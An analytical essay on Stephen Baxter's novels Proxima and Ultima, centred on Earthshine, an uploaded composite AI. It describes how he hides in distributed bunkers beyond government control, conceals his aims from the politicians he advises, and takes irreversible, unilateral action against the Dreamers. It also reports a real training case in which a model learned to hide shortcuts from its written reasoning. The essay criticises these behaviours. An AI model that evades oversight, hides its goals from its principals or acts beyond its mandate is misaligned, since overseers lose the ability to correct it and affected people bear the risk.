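# Stephen Baxter's Proxima and Ultima and their composite AI, Earthshine

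## The two novels and the world they describe

*Proxima* (2013) and *Ultima* (2014) are linked science fiction novels by the British writer Stephen Baxter. The first is about the forced settlement of a planet orbiting Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun. The second takes the survivors through other versions of human history and on to the end of time. Both books feature Earthshine, an artificial mind made from nine human minds. No government can restrain him, and he has a long-term plan of his own.

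Baxter, born in Liverpool in 1957, has degrees in mathematics and engineering and is a Chartered Engineer, according to the biography in Barnes & Noble's *Proxima*. SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen* ranks him with Greg Bear and Gregory Benford as perhaps the most successful modern writers at combining space adventure with hard science fiction, which tries to stay within physics.

Gollancz published *Proxima* on 19 September 2013 and *Ultima* on 27 November 2014, according to Stephen Baxter's website, which also has a short prequel, "Yuri Eden on Mars". The collection *Obelisk* followed in August 2016, and four of its seventeen stories share the novels' setting, according to Worlds in Ink's *Obelisk* (2017). Going by the contents list in Worlds Without End's *Obelisk*, three of those four date from 2011 and 2012, so Baxter was writing short fiction set in this future before the first novel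 appeared.

Hachette's blurb for *Proxima* doesn't match the novel. It sets the story in the 27th century, when a man called Yuri Jones is sent to the star with a thousand others. In the finished text, the hero is Yuri Eden, born in 2067, the year is 2166, and the ship carries two hundred colonists. The blurb seems to describe an earlier plan for the book.

### Earth after the Jolts

By 2166, Earth has been through a long climate disaster. A series of shocks known as the Jolts and a war over Kashmir badly damaged the planet, and Yuri has heard that its whole middle belt overheated, dried out and emptied. The very rich survive near the poles, according to The Register's *Proxima and Ultima*.

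The Heroic Generation fought the disaster with planetary engineering and strong AI, meaning machine minds at or beyond the human level. By Yuri's second life, people say "Heroic Generation" with contempt. In the prequel story, a fellow inmate on Mars asks him what it felt like to be a "Waster" and mentions trials that are still going on. The distaste extends to fashion, and at a rocket launch in 2155 the important guests make a point of using binoculars to show that they don't have engineered eyes.

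Letson notes in *Russell Letson reviews Stephen Baxter* that the new order has "made illegal retrospectively" some of the Heroic Generation's technologies, including strong AI, and prosecutes even the descendants of the people it holds responsible. An engineer who lawfully built a thinking machine in the 21st century could become an offender decades later, and his grandchildren could be prosecuted for it.

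Despite the law, three of the most powerful machines are still running in the 2160s, too strong for any state to contain. The novels call them the Core AIs, and Earthshine is one of them. Unlike the other two, he comes from uploads, which are software models of particular people's brains, meant to think as those people do. The state also breaks its own ban. Prisco points out in *Take a wild trip to our nearest stellar neighbor in Proxima* that Angelia, the thinking starship in the first novel, is more or less illegal too, and that her official backers launch her anyway.

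The ban comes with a philosophy that Angelia calls incarnate-humanism. Its central tenet is that only a physical human presence counts as reaching a new world, which partly explains why the authorities ship people to Proxima in handcuffs when they could send probes.

The cold war explains the rest. The countries led by the UN and those led by China have divided up Earth, and then the solar system. China dominates everything from Earth's orbit outward, including Mars, the asteroids and the moons of Jupiter. The UN side has the hot, cramped inner solar system and a few shabby outposts on Mars. The largest outpost, Eden, is half colony and half labour camp. Neither power is gentle with its citizens. Armed police called Peacekeepers keep order in the UN zone, and Prisco quotes a Chinese officer who describes the UN system as "excessive individual freedom kept in check by excessive policing".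 The officer says that philosophers on his own side are working on how to fit some freedom into a tight collective. Prisco suspects that the Chinese system is probably just as authoritarian.

Miners on Mercury, which the UN controls, then upset the balance by digging up kernels, small alien wormholes that release vast energy. In Prisco's account, the energy comes from somewhere else, perhaps from violent events among distant stars, and engineers learn to turn the flow on and off long before anybody understands it. The first kernel-driven ship, the *International-One*, takes off from Mercury in 2155. Eleven years later a much larger one, the *Ad Astra*, is on its way to Proxima, accelerating at a constant one gravity. Its crew expect the trip to take three years and seven months. That is about right, because a ship that speeds up at one gravity to the halfway point and then brakes at the same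 rate covers 4.2 light years in about three and a half years by its own clocks, while nearly six years pass on Earth.

China has no kernels. The scientist George Kalinski, who has spent years working on an older kind of starship, finds the timing of the kernels' discovery suspicious. He tells his daughter that if he were a conspiracy theorist, he would think somebody had planted them under Mercury for people to find at just this moment. "It's as if we're somehow being allowed to cheat," he says at the launch.

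### *Proxima*

The hero goes by Yuri Eden, which is not his real name. Somebody on Mars named him Yuri after the first cosmonaut, and Eden is the name of the colony. Around his teens, he went into a cryogenic tank on Earth and slept for some eighty years. Accounts of why differ. In the prequel, Yuri says it was an experiment to shrink the footprint of an overcrowded generation, with banks of sleepers under the Antarctic ice, but the inmate he is talking to says Yuri's parents got rid of him. Prisco reads the novel as hinting that the parents were powerful and wanted their son out of reach of the coming retribution. In *Proxima*, a review for the National Space Society, Skran calls Yuri's identity a central mystery of the book and thinks Baxter treats readers fairly by quietly planting the answer.

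In 2166 Yuri steals a rover on Mars to get an hour outdoors, crashes it, and is injected in the neck by a Peacekeeper. He wakes in full gravity and is overjoyed because he thinks he is on Earth, but he is aboard the *Ad Astra*, a month into its voyage. To fill the ship, the authorities had carried out a "sweep" while he was unconscious, rounding up prisoners and other people nobody would miss. A speech in the novel, which *Books* reproduces, gives the official reasoning that "Nobody wants to be a settler", although people will volunteer to be first on a new world or to live on one that others have already tamed.

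When the engines cut out in 2169, the passengers riot within seconds. The crew gas them, cuff them to chairs and fly them down to the third planet in small groups. Each group gets its own site and a robot called a colonisation unit, or ColU, to help it farm. The ship then goes home. The conscripts have orders to stay put and have children, so that the UN has a population on the planet before the Chinese arrive in force. Yuri's group names the planet Per Ardua as a sour joke, because the name combines with the ship's to make the motto *per ardua ad astra*, "through hardship to the stars".

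Per Ardua keeps one face to its star, so on the day side the sun never moves. The members of Yuri's group start killing one another almost at once. Eventually only Yuri and Mardina Jones are left. Jones is an officer of the *Ad Astra* whose commander had left her behind to fill a dead conscript's place. With the ColU they manage to start a farm, watch the stick-like natives they call builders, and, without much enthusiasm on either side, have a daughter, Beth. The ColU works out that the builders are intelligent. When the builders move the lake that the farm depends on, the family has to follow the water, against orders. On the way they meet other groups of survivors heading for the point directly under the star.

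The other half of the novel follows Stef Kalinski, George's daughter. She is eleven when she watches the *International-One* lift off from Mercury, and all she asks about it is how kernels work. She makes a career of finding out, and through her work she meets UN politicians, Earthshine, and Michael King, the industrialist behind the first kernel ship. It also takes her back to Mercury, where diggers have found a second alien object, the first Hatch, hundreds of kilometres down.

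A Hatch is a gateway that carries people between worlds at the speed of light. Crossing from the Hatch on Mercury to the one found in Yuri's side of the story, on Per Ardua, therefore takes more than four years by the calendar. A Hatch can also change history, as Stef is the first to discover. When the one on Mercury opens, she has a twin sister, Penelope, whom she has never seen before but everybody else has always known. Deighton (2019), in *Proxima by Stephen Baxter*, describes the inconsistencies that the change leaves behind. Stef used to be Stephanie Penelope and is now Stephanie Karen, yet she remembers her old life, and her old name is still on her mother's headstone. Most of the later plot depends on this episode because it establishes that an outside power can edit the past in these books.

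By now the two blocs are close to war. Diplomats and scientists from both sides, helped by the Core AIs, try to prevent it while the armed forces prepare. Because the Hatches are linked, a war could now spread to Proxima. Yuri and Stef step through a Hatch on Per Ardua and come out in a place they do not recognise. A spaceship lands, and a soldier in Roman gear climbs out. The book ends there, apart from a closing passage that returns to the "minds diffuse and antique" of its prologue, the beings Earthshine calls the Dreamers.

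### *Ultima*

The soldier is a centurion, Quintus Fabius of the star vessel *Malleus Jesu*, who speaks a descendant of classical Latin and takes Yuri and Stef prisoner. In his history the Roman Empire never fell. Its people found kernels on Earth long before they had the science to understand them, and they now fly starships while still keeping slaves and carrying swords. Rome's rivals are the Xin, who correspond to the Chinese, and the Brikanti, who correspond roughly to the British. Beth and Stef's twin have ended up with the Brikanti. War among the three powers has spread into the solar system. Later the travellers pass into another history, dominated by the Incas, and the story moves on to a younger generation, a shift Marlowe (2014) complains about in *Ultima by Stephen Baxter*. Yuri asks the ColU what it is all for, "the kernels, the Hatches, the dumping of whole histories", and the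 answer comes in the last part of the novel, at the end of time. When the ColU hears the explanation, it calls it both "monstrous" and "magnificent".

Reviewers had trouble with the middle of this story. The Register found it implausible that a people could cross space for generations and stay Roman, and Marlowe found roughly the first two hundred pages a chore. *Book Review* (2014), also on *Ultima*, complains that the cast keeps growing while the reader has little reason to care about the new characters, but it rates the ending as Baxter at his best.

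### The three machine minds

The machine characters got better reviews than the human ones. The Register calls them perhaps the best-drawn characters in the first novel, and thinks Baxter found their inner lives more interesting than those of his humans. Skran felt as much sympathy for them as for the people in *Proxima*. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Proxima* is less favourable. It describes Earthshine as a suave, untrustworthy stock figure and the strong AIs as a convenient way to solve plot problems.

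Angelia, both a mind and a starship, left Mercury for Proxima by light sail years before the *Ad Astra* set out. The ColU that lands with Yuri's group is in theory a simple farm robot, and it is still with him in the second book. Earthshine is the Core AI made from uploads. By 2155, when Michael King comes to Mercury to launch his ship, George Kalinski already assumes that Earthshine or one of his rivals is paying for it.

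## How Earthshine was made and why no government controls him

Earthshine describes how he was made in a speech from *Proxima* that Prisco quotes. He begins with people's fear that the machines the Heroic Generation was building to match human minds might not care whether humans flourished and might "pursue different agendas". He says people feared this because the machines were not human and ran on an entirely different substrate, computer hardware instead of a brain.

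The remedy was to start from a person. Engineers could copy a mind that already had human concerns instead of designing one and then trying to add them. That way they wouldn't need to write down everything people care about, which nobody has ever managed to do. The copy would have the donor's affection, conscience and fear of death, along with everything else in the donor's head.

Earthshine first says that the project asked for volunteers, then corrects himself and says that "the hyper-rich of the Heroic Generation competed for places". Surgeons opened the heads of those who won places, and nanoprobes, machines small enough to move around inside a skull, surveyed their brains. Engineers then modelled the results in a vast suite of software. Earthshine puts the count at a hundred billion neurons, or nerve cells, and a quadrillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to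 another. The method assumes that a person's memories and character lie in the pattern of these connections, so software that reproduces the pattern closely enough will think as the donor did.

Real neuroscience is a long way from building a mind like Earthshine. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. It contains about half a billion synapses, roughly one two-millionth of Earthshine's number, and it shows how neurons connect but doesn't work as a mind.

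Prisco explains that Earthshine, unlike an ordinary upload, combines nine uploaded minds while keeping part of the self of one main original. That is presumably why he says "my head" and "my skull" in the speech, even though he was made from nine people. He feels partly human and says, "On some level I remain human enough."

There is much less evidence about how the other two Core AIs began. Kara.Reviews describes the strong AIs of the Heroic Generation as products of "brain scans and deep learning networks", but doesn't specify which method produced which AI. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, trains a large artificial network on data until it performs well. If Earthshine came from the brain scans, the other two probably came from deep learning. The order of events in his speech also suggests this, since people were already worried about AIs when somebody proposed uploading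 as a new approach.

### Would a human origin help?

Uploading deals with only one of the two grounds for the fear. Earthshine started out human, but he runs on hardware just as the other Core AIs do. This matters because much of people's concern for human well-being is concern for themselves. They want clean air because they breathe it, and a stable climate because they have to eat. A mind in a computer needs neither, so whatever concern Earthshine still has for humanity depends on memory and sympathy, and he has had a long time to lose both.

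Even if Earthshine's concern for humanity survived the copying intact, it wouldn't make him obedient. People who care about humanity disagree about what is good for it, and some are willing to impose their answer on everybody else. The Heroic Generation is an example. Letson reports that its critics condemn its "hubristic planetary engineering schemes", but the engineers thought they were rescuing the human race. Yuri, whose parents were among them, still says in the opening pages of *Ultima* that they set out to save the world from the climate shocks and succeeded. A copy of such a person would fully share humanity's concerns, and might well try to remake the planet again without asking.

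The engineers copied very rich people who had competed to be chosen. Such a contest favors people who are good at winning contests and badly want a place, and the novel gives no sign that anyone screened the candidates for kindness or restraint. The donors also came from the generation that later governments put on trial, so if Earthshine inherited their loyalties, he may also have inherited a strong reason to avoid the authorities.

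Using nine people might have been a safeguard, since a mixture could dilute one donor's cruelty or another's recklessness. But dilution works only on traits that the donors don't share, and all nine seem to have come from the same small, wealthy class. It also works poorly when one donor dominates, as one does here, so Earthshine seems closer to one person with some traits from eight others than to an equal mixture of nine.

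His conduct offers some evidence on the other side. He helps try to head off the war between the UN and China, as a mind that cared about people would. But the other Core AIs, which have no human originals, help too, so uploading can't explain his help. All three may just prefer not to have a war on the planet that houses them. Their help is not enough. According to the publisher's summary in the German edition of *Ultima*, the fighting escalates until it wrecks the solar system.

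Earthshine's human ancestry did not reassure people. Kara.Reviews observes that no one trusts the strong AIs, and he seems to be no exception. This distrust is reasonable. The claim that he remains "human enough" comes from Earthshine himself, who has every motive to give a comforting answer, and it doesn't specify what he is human enough for.

### Why nobody can switch him off

Courts can enforce the ban on strong AI against people, such as engineers, but they have no way to bring Earthshine to court. The Register calls him "too powerful and unstoppable to ignore".

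Philip Brock's hostile 2016 Goodreads review gives the most useful account of where that power comes from. He recalls that in *Proxima* the Core AIs hide in distributed underground bunkers and are self-sufficient but deeply embedded in human affairs. Each of these traits rules out one way a government might try to control them.

Depth protects the machines from attack, but being spread over several sites probably protects them more. A state could in principle storm or bomb a single bunker, but it would have to take several sites more or less at once, and if it missed one it would have made an enemy of whatever was left. Because the machines look after their own supplies, a state also couldn't stop them by cutting off their electricity or withholding repairs.

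Despite those defences, a government could seal the tunnels, cut the cables and forget about Earthshine if he kept to himself, but his role in human affairs makes this impossible. Prisco counts him among the powerful figures whom Stef Kalinski has to deal with as a science adviser to UN politicians, so the people who would have to order his removal are people who use him. They would lose his help in the middle of a cold war, with no guarantee that the other side would give up its own dealings with the Core AIs, so each bloc has a reason to wait for the other to act first.

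Letson, who reviewed *Proxima* together with a novel by Neal Asher, saw in both books callous governments "wielding powers that they are not up to controlling". This is literally true of the kernels, an energy source that the UN uses to fly ships but doesn't understand. Earthshine is a stranger case because he has purposes of his own, and a politician who takes his advice can't easily tell whether they are using him or he is using them.

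His protection is limited because the bunkers are on Earth. The war at the end of *Proxima* destroys Mercury and leads to a bombardment of Earth. By the start of *Ultima*, Earthshine has arranged to be carried to Mars, according to another Goodreads reviewer, Mark. No state could besiege him in his bunkers, but when he has to leave, someone must transport him, and he depends on the ship during the voyage.

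### What people know about the Core AIs

In the novels, the public knows that the Core AIs exist and that they are left over from the Heroic Generation, and politicians routinely consult them. Earthshine is therefore unlike the familiar hidden machine that grows powerful before anyone notices it.

People don't know what the Core AIs are doing or why. George Kalinski, for example, guesses that a Core AI paid for the *International-One*, but he can't say which one. People also don't know the identity of Earthshine's main original. Prisco, writing before the sequel came out, saw hints in *Proxima* that this identity might be very relevant to the story, and thought other reviewers had missed them. A government that doesn't know whose mind it is dealing with will struggle to guess what that mind wants, even if the mind is as human as its makers hoped.

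Baxter's short fiction does little to fill the gaps. The most likely source is "A Journey to Amasia", which came out in the magazine *Arc* in 2012, the year before *Proxima*, according to Author Wars' *A Journey to Amasia*. Geary (2016) places the story in the same setting as the novels and describes it as being about a data miner who explores the centre of the Earth. The Core AIs, the strongest in that setting, also live underground, but Geary doesn't mention them, and the resemblance is too thin to support any claim about how they began or what they want.

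### Machines that talk like people

Brock, who joined Goodreads just to review *Ultima*, complains about the bunkers and says he came to dread any conversation involving an AI. He argues that a true AI should be completely inscrutable, so people can't tell what it is thinking or whether it is sincere. He thinks Baxter builds up the Core AIs this way but spoils the effect as soon as they talk, because they "barely sound like averagely intelligent human beings". He also asks why two machines would speak aloud to each other when they could use a wireless link. His main example is a line of dialogue that the narration says the ColU "breathed".

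It makes sense that Earthshine talks like a person, because he is made of people. Uploading was meant to produce a mind that other minds could recognise. If he had talked like an oracle, the engineers would have had reason to think the copy had gone wrong.

Brock's argument also conflates two kinds of inscrutability. A mind can be hard to read because its speech is alien, or because its speech is ordinary but doesn't reveal its intentions. Brock mentions skilful manipulation as something to fear, and a skilful manipulator would surely sound normal. The smooth manner that Kara.Reviews holds against Earthshine fits the second kind. The same review likens him to the industrialist Michael King, but Earthshine's donors were very rich people who had beaten other very rich people to a place, so it makes sense that he would remind a reader of a tycoon.

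Even for Earthshine, this reply explains only why he sounds human, not why he should sound dull. Nine joined minds with long practice at handling governments should be formidable in conversation, so his origins don't excuse the dialogue if a reader finds it flat.

This explanation doesn't apply to the ColU, a farm robot with no human donor. In the first scene of *Ultima* it fusses over the ailing Yuri, calls him its friend and passes on Stef's joke about drinking with the legionaries to get rid of the taste of their fish sauce. Baxter offers an explanation of sorts when the ColU says it has left its original programming far behind, and by then it has had decades of Yuri's company to learn from. That might account for the warmth and even the gossip, but not for the breath.

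Many readers still enjoy the machines' chat. Skran thinks *Proxima* handles its exchanges between humans and AIs "especially well". The robot readers like best is the ColU, though it has the least reason to sound human. In Goodreads reviews of the first novel, Carly names it as her favourite character, and Mårten Ericson calls it the only truly interesting mind in a book where, he says, everyone sneers at everyone all the time. Brock dislikes the human dialogue as much as the machines', so at least part of his objection is to how Baxter writes speech in general. The rest is a disagreement about how a thinking machine should sound.

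## What Earthshine conceals and what he plans

Earthshine's clients know that he is powerful and that he comes from human minds, but he doesn't tell them what he wants. In *Proxima* his visible work is keeping the peace, and a politician could easily take that for his whole purpose. In *Ultima* he turns out to have a quarrel with the Dreamers, the ancient minds behind the kernels and Hatches. Mark Yon (2014), in *Ultima by Stephen Baxter*, outlines the plan that follows from this quarrel and notes that the novel reveals it only "eventually", so readers don't know it at first either.

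He also hides how much he has worked out. Most powerful people in the novels treat kernels as fuel and Hatches as territory, while Earthshine wants to know who made them. George Kalinski suggested in 2155 that somebody had planted the kernels, but it's unclear when Earthshine first took that idea seriously. If he did while still advising the UN, he let his clients build a fleet around something he thought might be bait.

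The identity of his main original is Earthshine's most personal secret. Prisco expected *Ultima* to reveal it, and Yon reports that the sequel explains who Yuri Eden's father was and why Yuri ended up on the ship to Proxima, though Yon withholds the father's name. Like the original, the father belonged to the Heroic Generation, was probably powerful, and had reason to fear the trials. Neither reviewer says the two are the same man, so this is an inference, though a strong one. If it is right, Earthshine was advising the UN while his own son was one of the UN's conscripts.

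Baxter returned to secretive machines in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), a technical paper he wrote with Andreas Hein of the Initiative for Interstellar Studies. The paper discusses HAL, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. HAL knows that the voyage is really a mission to investigate an alien monolith, but the two pilots don't, and having to keep lying to them makes him break down. Earthshine shows no such strain. He chose his own secrets and they serve his own ends, whereas HAL's superiors imposed a secret that put him at odds with the crew he worked beside.

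Real AI models can also leave things out without having a secret plan. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the working it sets down before it answers. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned to write about shortcuts less often without giving them up. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Earthshine, by contrast, knows what he is hiding and from whom, and he hides it to reach a distant goal.

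### From Earth to the end of time

Earthshine's plan starts with an escape, because his bunkers are on a planet under bombardment. According to a 2015 review on the blog Tzer Island, a ship takes on the mission of saving him as war approaches because he holds information that could help human civilisation survive, or help survivors rebuild it. This gives him a claim to a place on board even if nobody trusts him.

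The events on Mars take place in the Roman history. Its peoples fly starships but have never developed computers, so they have had no reason to ban thinking machines and have no experts who could examine one. Earthshine has lost his fortress, but only a few fellow travellers in this history know enough to fear him.

In *Ultima*, according to David Switzer (2016), Earthshine is trying to find out who built the Hatches, and he thinks he has found them on Mars. This location fits the first novel's opening lines, which Letson quotes. They place the dreaming minds "in the heart of a hundred billion worlds", in a "chthonic", or underground, silence. If such minds live inside planets generally, Earthshine could look for them under the ground he stood on, without crossing the galaxy.

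By this time he also had better evidence than Kalinski had in 2155. History had changed, and in the new history the Romans had found kernels too. One convenient discovery could be luck, but two suggest that somebody wants people to have kernels.

Next, Yon says, Earthshine is determined to get the Dreamers' attention with a message and then stop them. Yuri's daughter Beth travels to Mars with her own daughter, Mardina, to talk him out of "any precipitous action", and the two women have to use the Hatches to survive. Yon also lists "literally planet-smashing events" among the novel's spectacles. He doesn't say that Earthshine causes one, but a message that endangers everybody nearby looks more like an attack than a greeting. An attack would make some sense, because minds that have spent billions of years inside rock might never notice a radio signal but could hardly ignore damage to the rock.

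Beth and Mardina fail to dissuade him, and the Hatches separate them. Beth comes out with Earthshine on a version of Per Ardua, while Mardina goes with a band of legionaries to Yupanquisuyu, a vast space habitat in the Inca history. Tzer Island's reviewer thinks the plan "bears fruit" in this new history, because it puts Earthshine, the ColU and several humans in a position to learn what the Dreamers have been doing and what the Hatches are for.

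They learn it billions of years in the future. David Ramirer, writing in German on Goodreads, complains that the characters have to repeat a long journey from the first book in this far future so that Baxter can fit in a huge amount of science. Earthshine gets his explanation, but there is little sign that he stops anybody, and the universe is still coming to an end. At Boundary's Edge, a science fiction review site, adds that the last pages bring in "a certain German regime" that has survived into the far future, which implies yet another altered history, and apparently whoever edits the past is still doing so.

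### What the Dreamers are and what they want

Goodreads reviewers say more about the Dreamers than professional critics, who mostly avoid spoilers. One calls them "micro organisms in the hearts of worlds". Another, Noémie Crowley, describes a single-celled civilisation that uses the energy released at the end of the universe to manipulate space and time. If the kernels draw on the same energy, people have been using it to power their starships.

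Johan Haneveld notes that the book speculates about the deep biosphere, the bacteria that live in the Earth's crust. Real microbes do live kilometres down in the rock, and some have so little energy that they may divide only once in centuries. No single cell could think, so a mind made of them would have to arise from signals among enormous numbers of cells, much as a human mind arises from neurons. It would be slow, very old and spread through a whole planet, which fits the prologue's phrase "diffuse and antique".

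At Boundary's Edge understands the premise more broadly, as a single mind shared by all life in the universe and working towards an agenda for all of history. The reviewer calls this "the Gaia principle writ large" and finds it ridiculous. The Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock developed in the 1970s, holds that life on Earth and its surroundings regulate themselves as one system, and most versions of it don't involve a mind. The reviewer's main complaint is that Baxter never makes clear how a universal mind would function, so it feels like mysticism in a book of otherwise hard science. Distance is certainly a problem, because a question and answer between the sun and Proxima would take more than eight years at the speed of light, and even a Hatch is no faster, though the delay might not matter to a mind with billions of years.

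The best clue to what the Dreamers want comes from the Romans. Nigel Watson, in Starburst's *Book Review: Ultima*, says the Romans are compelled to use kernels to create new Hatches without knowing their meaning or purpose. Kernels would then be part of an exchange in which a civilisation gets starships and in return spreads Hatches from world to world. This would also explain why the Dreamers might discard one history and try another, since some civilisations would build more Hatches than others.

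It doesn't explain why the Dreamers want Hatches. In a speech near the end of *Ultima*, the speaker says that if the universe is to be brief, it "is beautiful nonetheless, and deserves to be apprehended to the full". This suggests that the Hatches help the Dreamers take in as much of the universe as they can before it ends. Bradley, another Goodreads reviewer, thinks instead that the intelligences are tampering with the past in a last attempt to escape the ending. His version gives them a more urgent motive, but the speech sounds like the view of minds that have accepted the end.

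The reader who described the micro-organisms says the Dreamers' motivation "never became the least bit clear", and that being told that one main timeline is more real than the others didn't help. The complaint is reasonable, because the Dreamers throw away histories that anyone who wanted to appreciate the universe in full might be expected to keep.

### The case for stopping them, and the cost

Earthshine has a serious reason to act. When the Dreamers change history, everyone in it either disappears or becomes someone with a different past, and the Dreamers do this without asking. The only exceptions are the few people who happen to pass through a Hatch, and Bradley notes that they remember their old universe. The Dreamers do this to entire worlds, and it would be an atrocity if a government did it to even one city.

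He also has an argument for secrecy. The great powers in both histories are fighting one another with kernels, and a ruler who heard that the kernels were a trap would probably keep using them as long as the enemy did. Open debate might only have given someone time to stop Earthshine.

But the people his plan would harm had no say in it. He put everyone on Mars at risk, and he knew that the minds he was provoking could respond by rewriting history. After he acted, the Inca history replaced the Roman one. If that was the Dreamers' response, he helped cause the kind of rewriting he objected to, and the Romans, the Xin and the Brikanti lost their world because of a quarrel that few of them had heard of.

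His best defence is that the Dreamers would have discarded the Roman history eventually. But another century would have mattered a great deal to the people living in it, and Earthshine couldn't know how long that history had left. He could have kept investigating quietly. He had a strong case for finding out what the Dreamers were doing, but a much weaker one for forcing a response from minds he didn't understand and had no proven way to stop.

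### Can a weaker mind check a stronger one?

Hein and Baxter's paper came out four years after *Ultima*, so it can't be a source for the novel, but it deals with a similar meeting. It describes a type of robot probe called an Ambassador, which would make first contact with aliens on humanity's behalf. Baxter had earlier suggested that such a probe would need orders not to harm the aliens' culture or endanger humanity, for instance by revealing where Earth is. People could publicly debate and agree on the rules before launch. Nobody sent Earthshine, and his mission has no such rules.

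Hein and Baxter argue that any alien intelligence the probe meets may well be a machine far more advanced than the probe, since it has probably had much longer to develop. They also argue, using a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem, that the probe could not prove the alien was safe even if it somehow had the alien's entire code.

The theorem is about what a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough to do arithmetic, can prove about its own proofs. For any statement X, if the system can prove "if X is provable here, then X is true", then it can prove X. In symbols, with □X for "X is provable", if ⊢ □X → X, then ⊢ X.

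A consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If it could, it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable here, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem would then let it prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. This is a difficulty for an AI trying to design a smarter successor and rely on the successor's conclusions without checking each one. Researchers call it the "Löbstacle" and have proposed several remedies.

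Hein and Baxter apply the theorem by letting X be "alien program is safe". The probe searches all possible proofs for one that proves X. They assert that a program able to prove the alien safe would have to be at least as powerful as the alien. Since the probe is weaker, they conclude that it can't prove even the conditional "if I find a proof that the alien program is safe, then it is safe", so it has no guarantee that the alien will react safely.

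The conclusion may be right in practice, but it doesn't follow from Löb's theorem. The theorem rules out the conditional statement only if the probe can't prove that the program is safe, which is the point in dispute. The paper argues that the probe can't because its powers of deduction are inferior, but it doesn't show that inferior powers are never enough. Sometimes they are enough. For example, if a brilliant theorem-proving program can only print text on a screen, a much simpler program could inspect its code, find no instruction that operates the airlock, and prove that it will never open the airlock.

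A different result, Rice's theorem, does set a firm limit, because it implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a given harmful thing. But this limit applies to strong and weak checkers alike, and it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. Hein and Baxter acknowledge that a formal argument might not apply to a real encounter, but they defend it by arguing that engineers already use formal proofs to verify software that must meet strict safety standards.

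The paper's argument about values is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. There are so many possible goals that a probe and an alien are very unlikely to share the same ones. But the paper goes too far in concluding that a meeting between one probe and one alien with different goals is "necessarily competitive", since two parties who want different things can both benefit, as a buyer and a seller can.

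On Mars, Earthshine is in the probe's position. He is the weaker mind, he doesn't have the Dreamers' code, and he has no good reason to think their goals match his. Hein and Baxter list observing, withdrawing and making contact among the things an Ambassador might do. Earthshine chose an option he couldn't reverse, although observing would have left him free to change his mind.

Hein and Baxter end their discussion of alien minds by hoping that empathy might help where proof can't. By empathy they mean the ability to relate to another's emotional state, not just predict what the other will do. It might lead one mind to understand the other's values and even adopt them. They don't explain how this would work between a probe and an alien, and it depends on the alien having something like emotions. Understanding someone's feelings also makes it easier to deceive them. Still, the speech about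 a brief and beautiful universe expresses a feeling that people can share, so the Dreamers may not be entirely beyond empathy. Earthshine, a mind made from nine people, was better equipped than most machines to look for common ground with them, but he planned to get their attention and then stop them.

### Detective or plot device

Earthshine's secrecy is also convenient for Baxter. Because Earthshine knows a great deal and says very little, he can supply any fact when the story needs it, and Baxter doesn't have to show how he learned it. Kara.Reviews jokes that the strong AIs "make for great deus ex machinae", after the gods lowered by crane to resolve the plots of ancient plays. Philip Brock complains on Goodreads that important developments in *Ultima* arrive as dry exposition, usually "reeled off by an AI", as if Baxter had left himself no other way to advance the plot.

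Tzer Island's reviewer sees Earthshine more kindly, as the detective in a mystery about the Dreamers. Fictional detectives often keep their theories to themselves until the last chapter, and readers don't hold it against them. But the reviewer adds that anyone who reads the book this way will find the rest of it to be padding that holds up the suspense. The Register's reviewer was similarly impatient, and thought the historical mish-mash would probably be a bit too irritating without the mystery of the kernels and Hatches.

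The detective reading holds up fairly well, because the reader also has some of the evidence. Kalinski voices his suspicion near the start of *Proxima*, the prologue puts the minds underground, and the Romans' kernels appear as expected. Earthshine is also an odd deus ex machina. That device gets people out of trouble, whereas Beth and Mardina have to flee through the Hatches after trying to stop him. Brock's complaint about exposition is harder to answer. Another Goodreads reviewer, Blind_guardian, objects that the ending has to fit in "a massive info-dump", the end of time, and the birth of Yuri's great-granddaughter.

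## Angelia and the ColU: machines deceived and underestimated

Earthshine hides his aims from people. George Kalinski likewise sends Angelia, the thinking starship he designed, to Proxima without telling her that the mission will destroy most of her. The ColU, the farm robot that lands with Yuri's group, tells the settlers what it learns, but for a long time most of them take little interest.

### What Angelia knows before she leaves

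Angelia first appears in the 2155 chapters of *Proxima*, which Barnes & Noble excerpts, where she walks across Mercury without a spacesuit. Her body is made of programmable matter, which can change shape on command, and it currently looks like a woman of about thirty. She turns one hand into a bunch of tiny sunflowers that follow the sun, and she swallows a pebble that later drops out of the back of her neck. Kalinski gave her this form so she could attend the ceremonies before her launch. Lex McGregor, a young space cadet, introduces her to eleven-year-old Stef as the other of Kalinski's "two daughters", and Letson says that Angelia thinks of herself as Stef's sister.

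Angelia talks freely about what she is. She says that a microwave beam from an old solar-power satellite will push her out of the solar system, and that "there is a me in here", or rather a million of them, a sisterhood "all sentient to a degree". But according to Prisco, she doesn't know that the mission plan requires the sacrifice of most of them. She tells Stef that Kalinski will surely explain the mission design, so she seems to believe that he has been open with her too.

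A few days before her own launch, Angelia stands beside Kalinski to watch the first kernel ship take off. He is miserable because the new drive has made his life's work look obsolete, and she puts a comforting arm around his shoulders.

### How the mission uses her up

Angelia leaves Mercury as a sail about a hundred kilometres wide, to catch as much of the beam as possible, and a few microns thick, to keep her light. Between the stars the width becomes a danger, because at her speed a grain of dust can hit like a bomb and a broad sail would run into many grains. She therefore reshapes herself into a long needle pointing at Proxima. Prisco adds that she also splits her consciousness among myriad droplets along the needle, so presumably one collision can't destroy the whole mind.

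Reactor's *On the Origin of Species* (2013) describes one copy, Angelia 5941, as a disc of carbon sheets a hundred metres across and a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Currents and stored charges in the carbon sustain her mind. Angelia speaks of a million selves, which fits the size of the sail, because a million such discs have the same total area as one disc a hundred kilometres wide. GamesRadar+ puts the number of disposable sails at only tens of thousands, each with its own consciousness.

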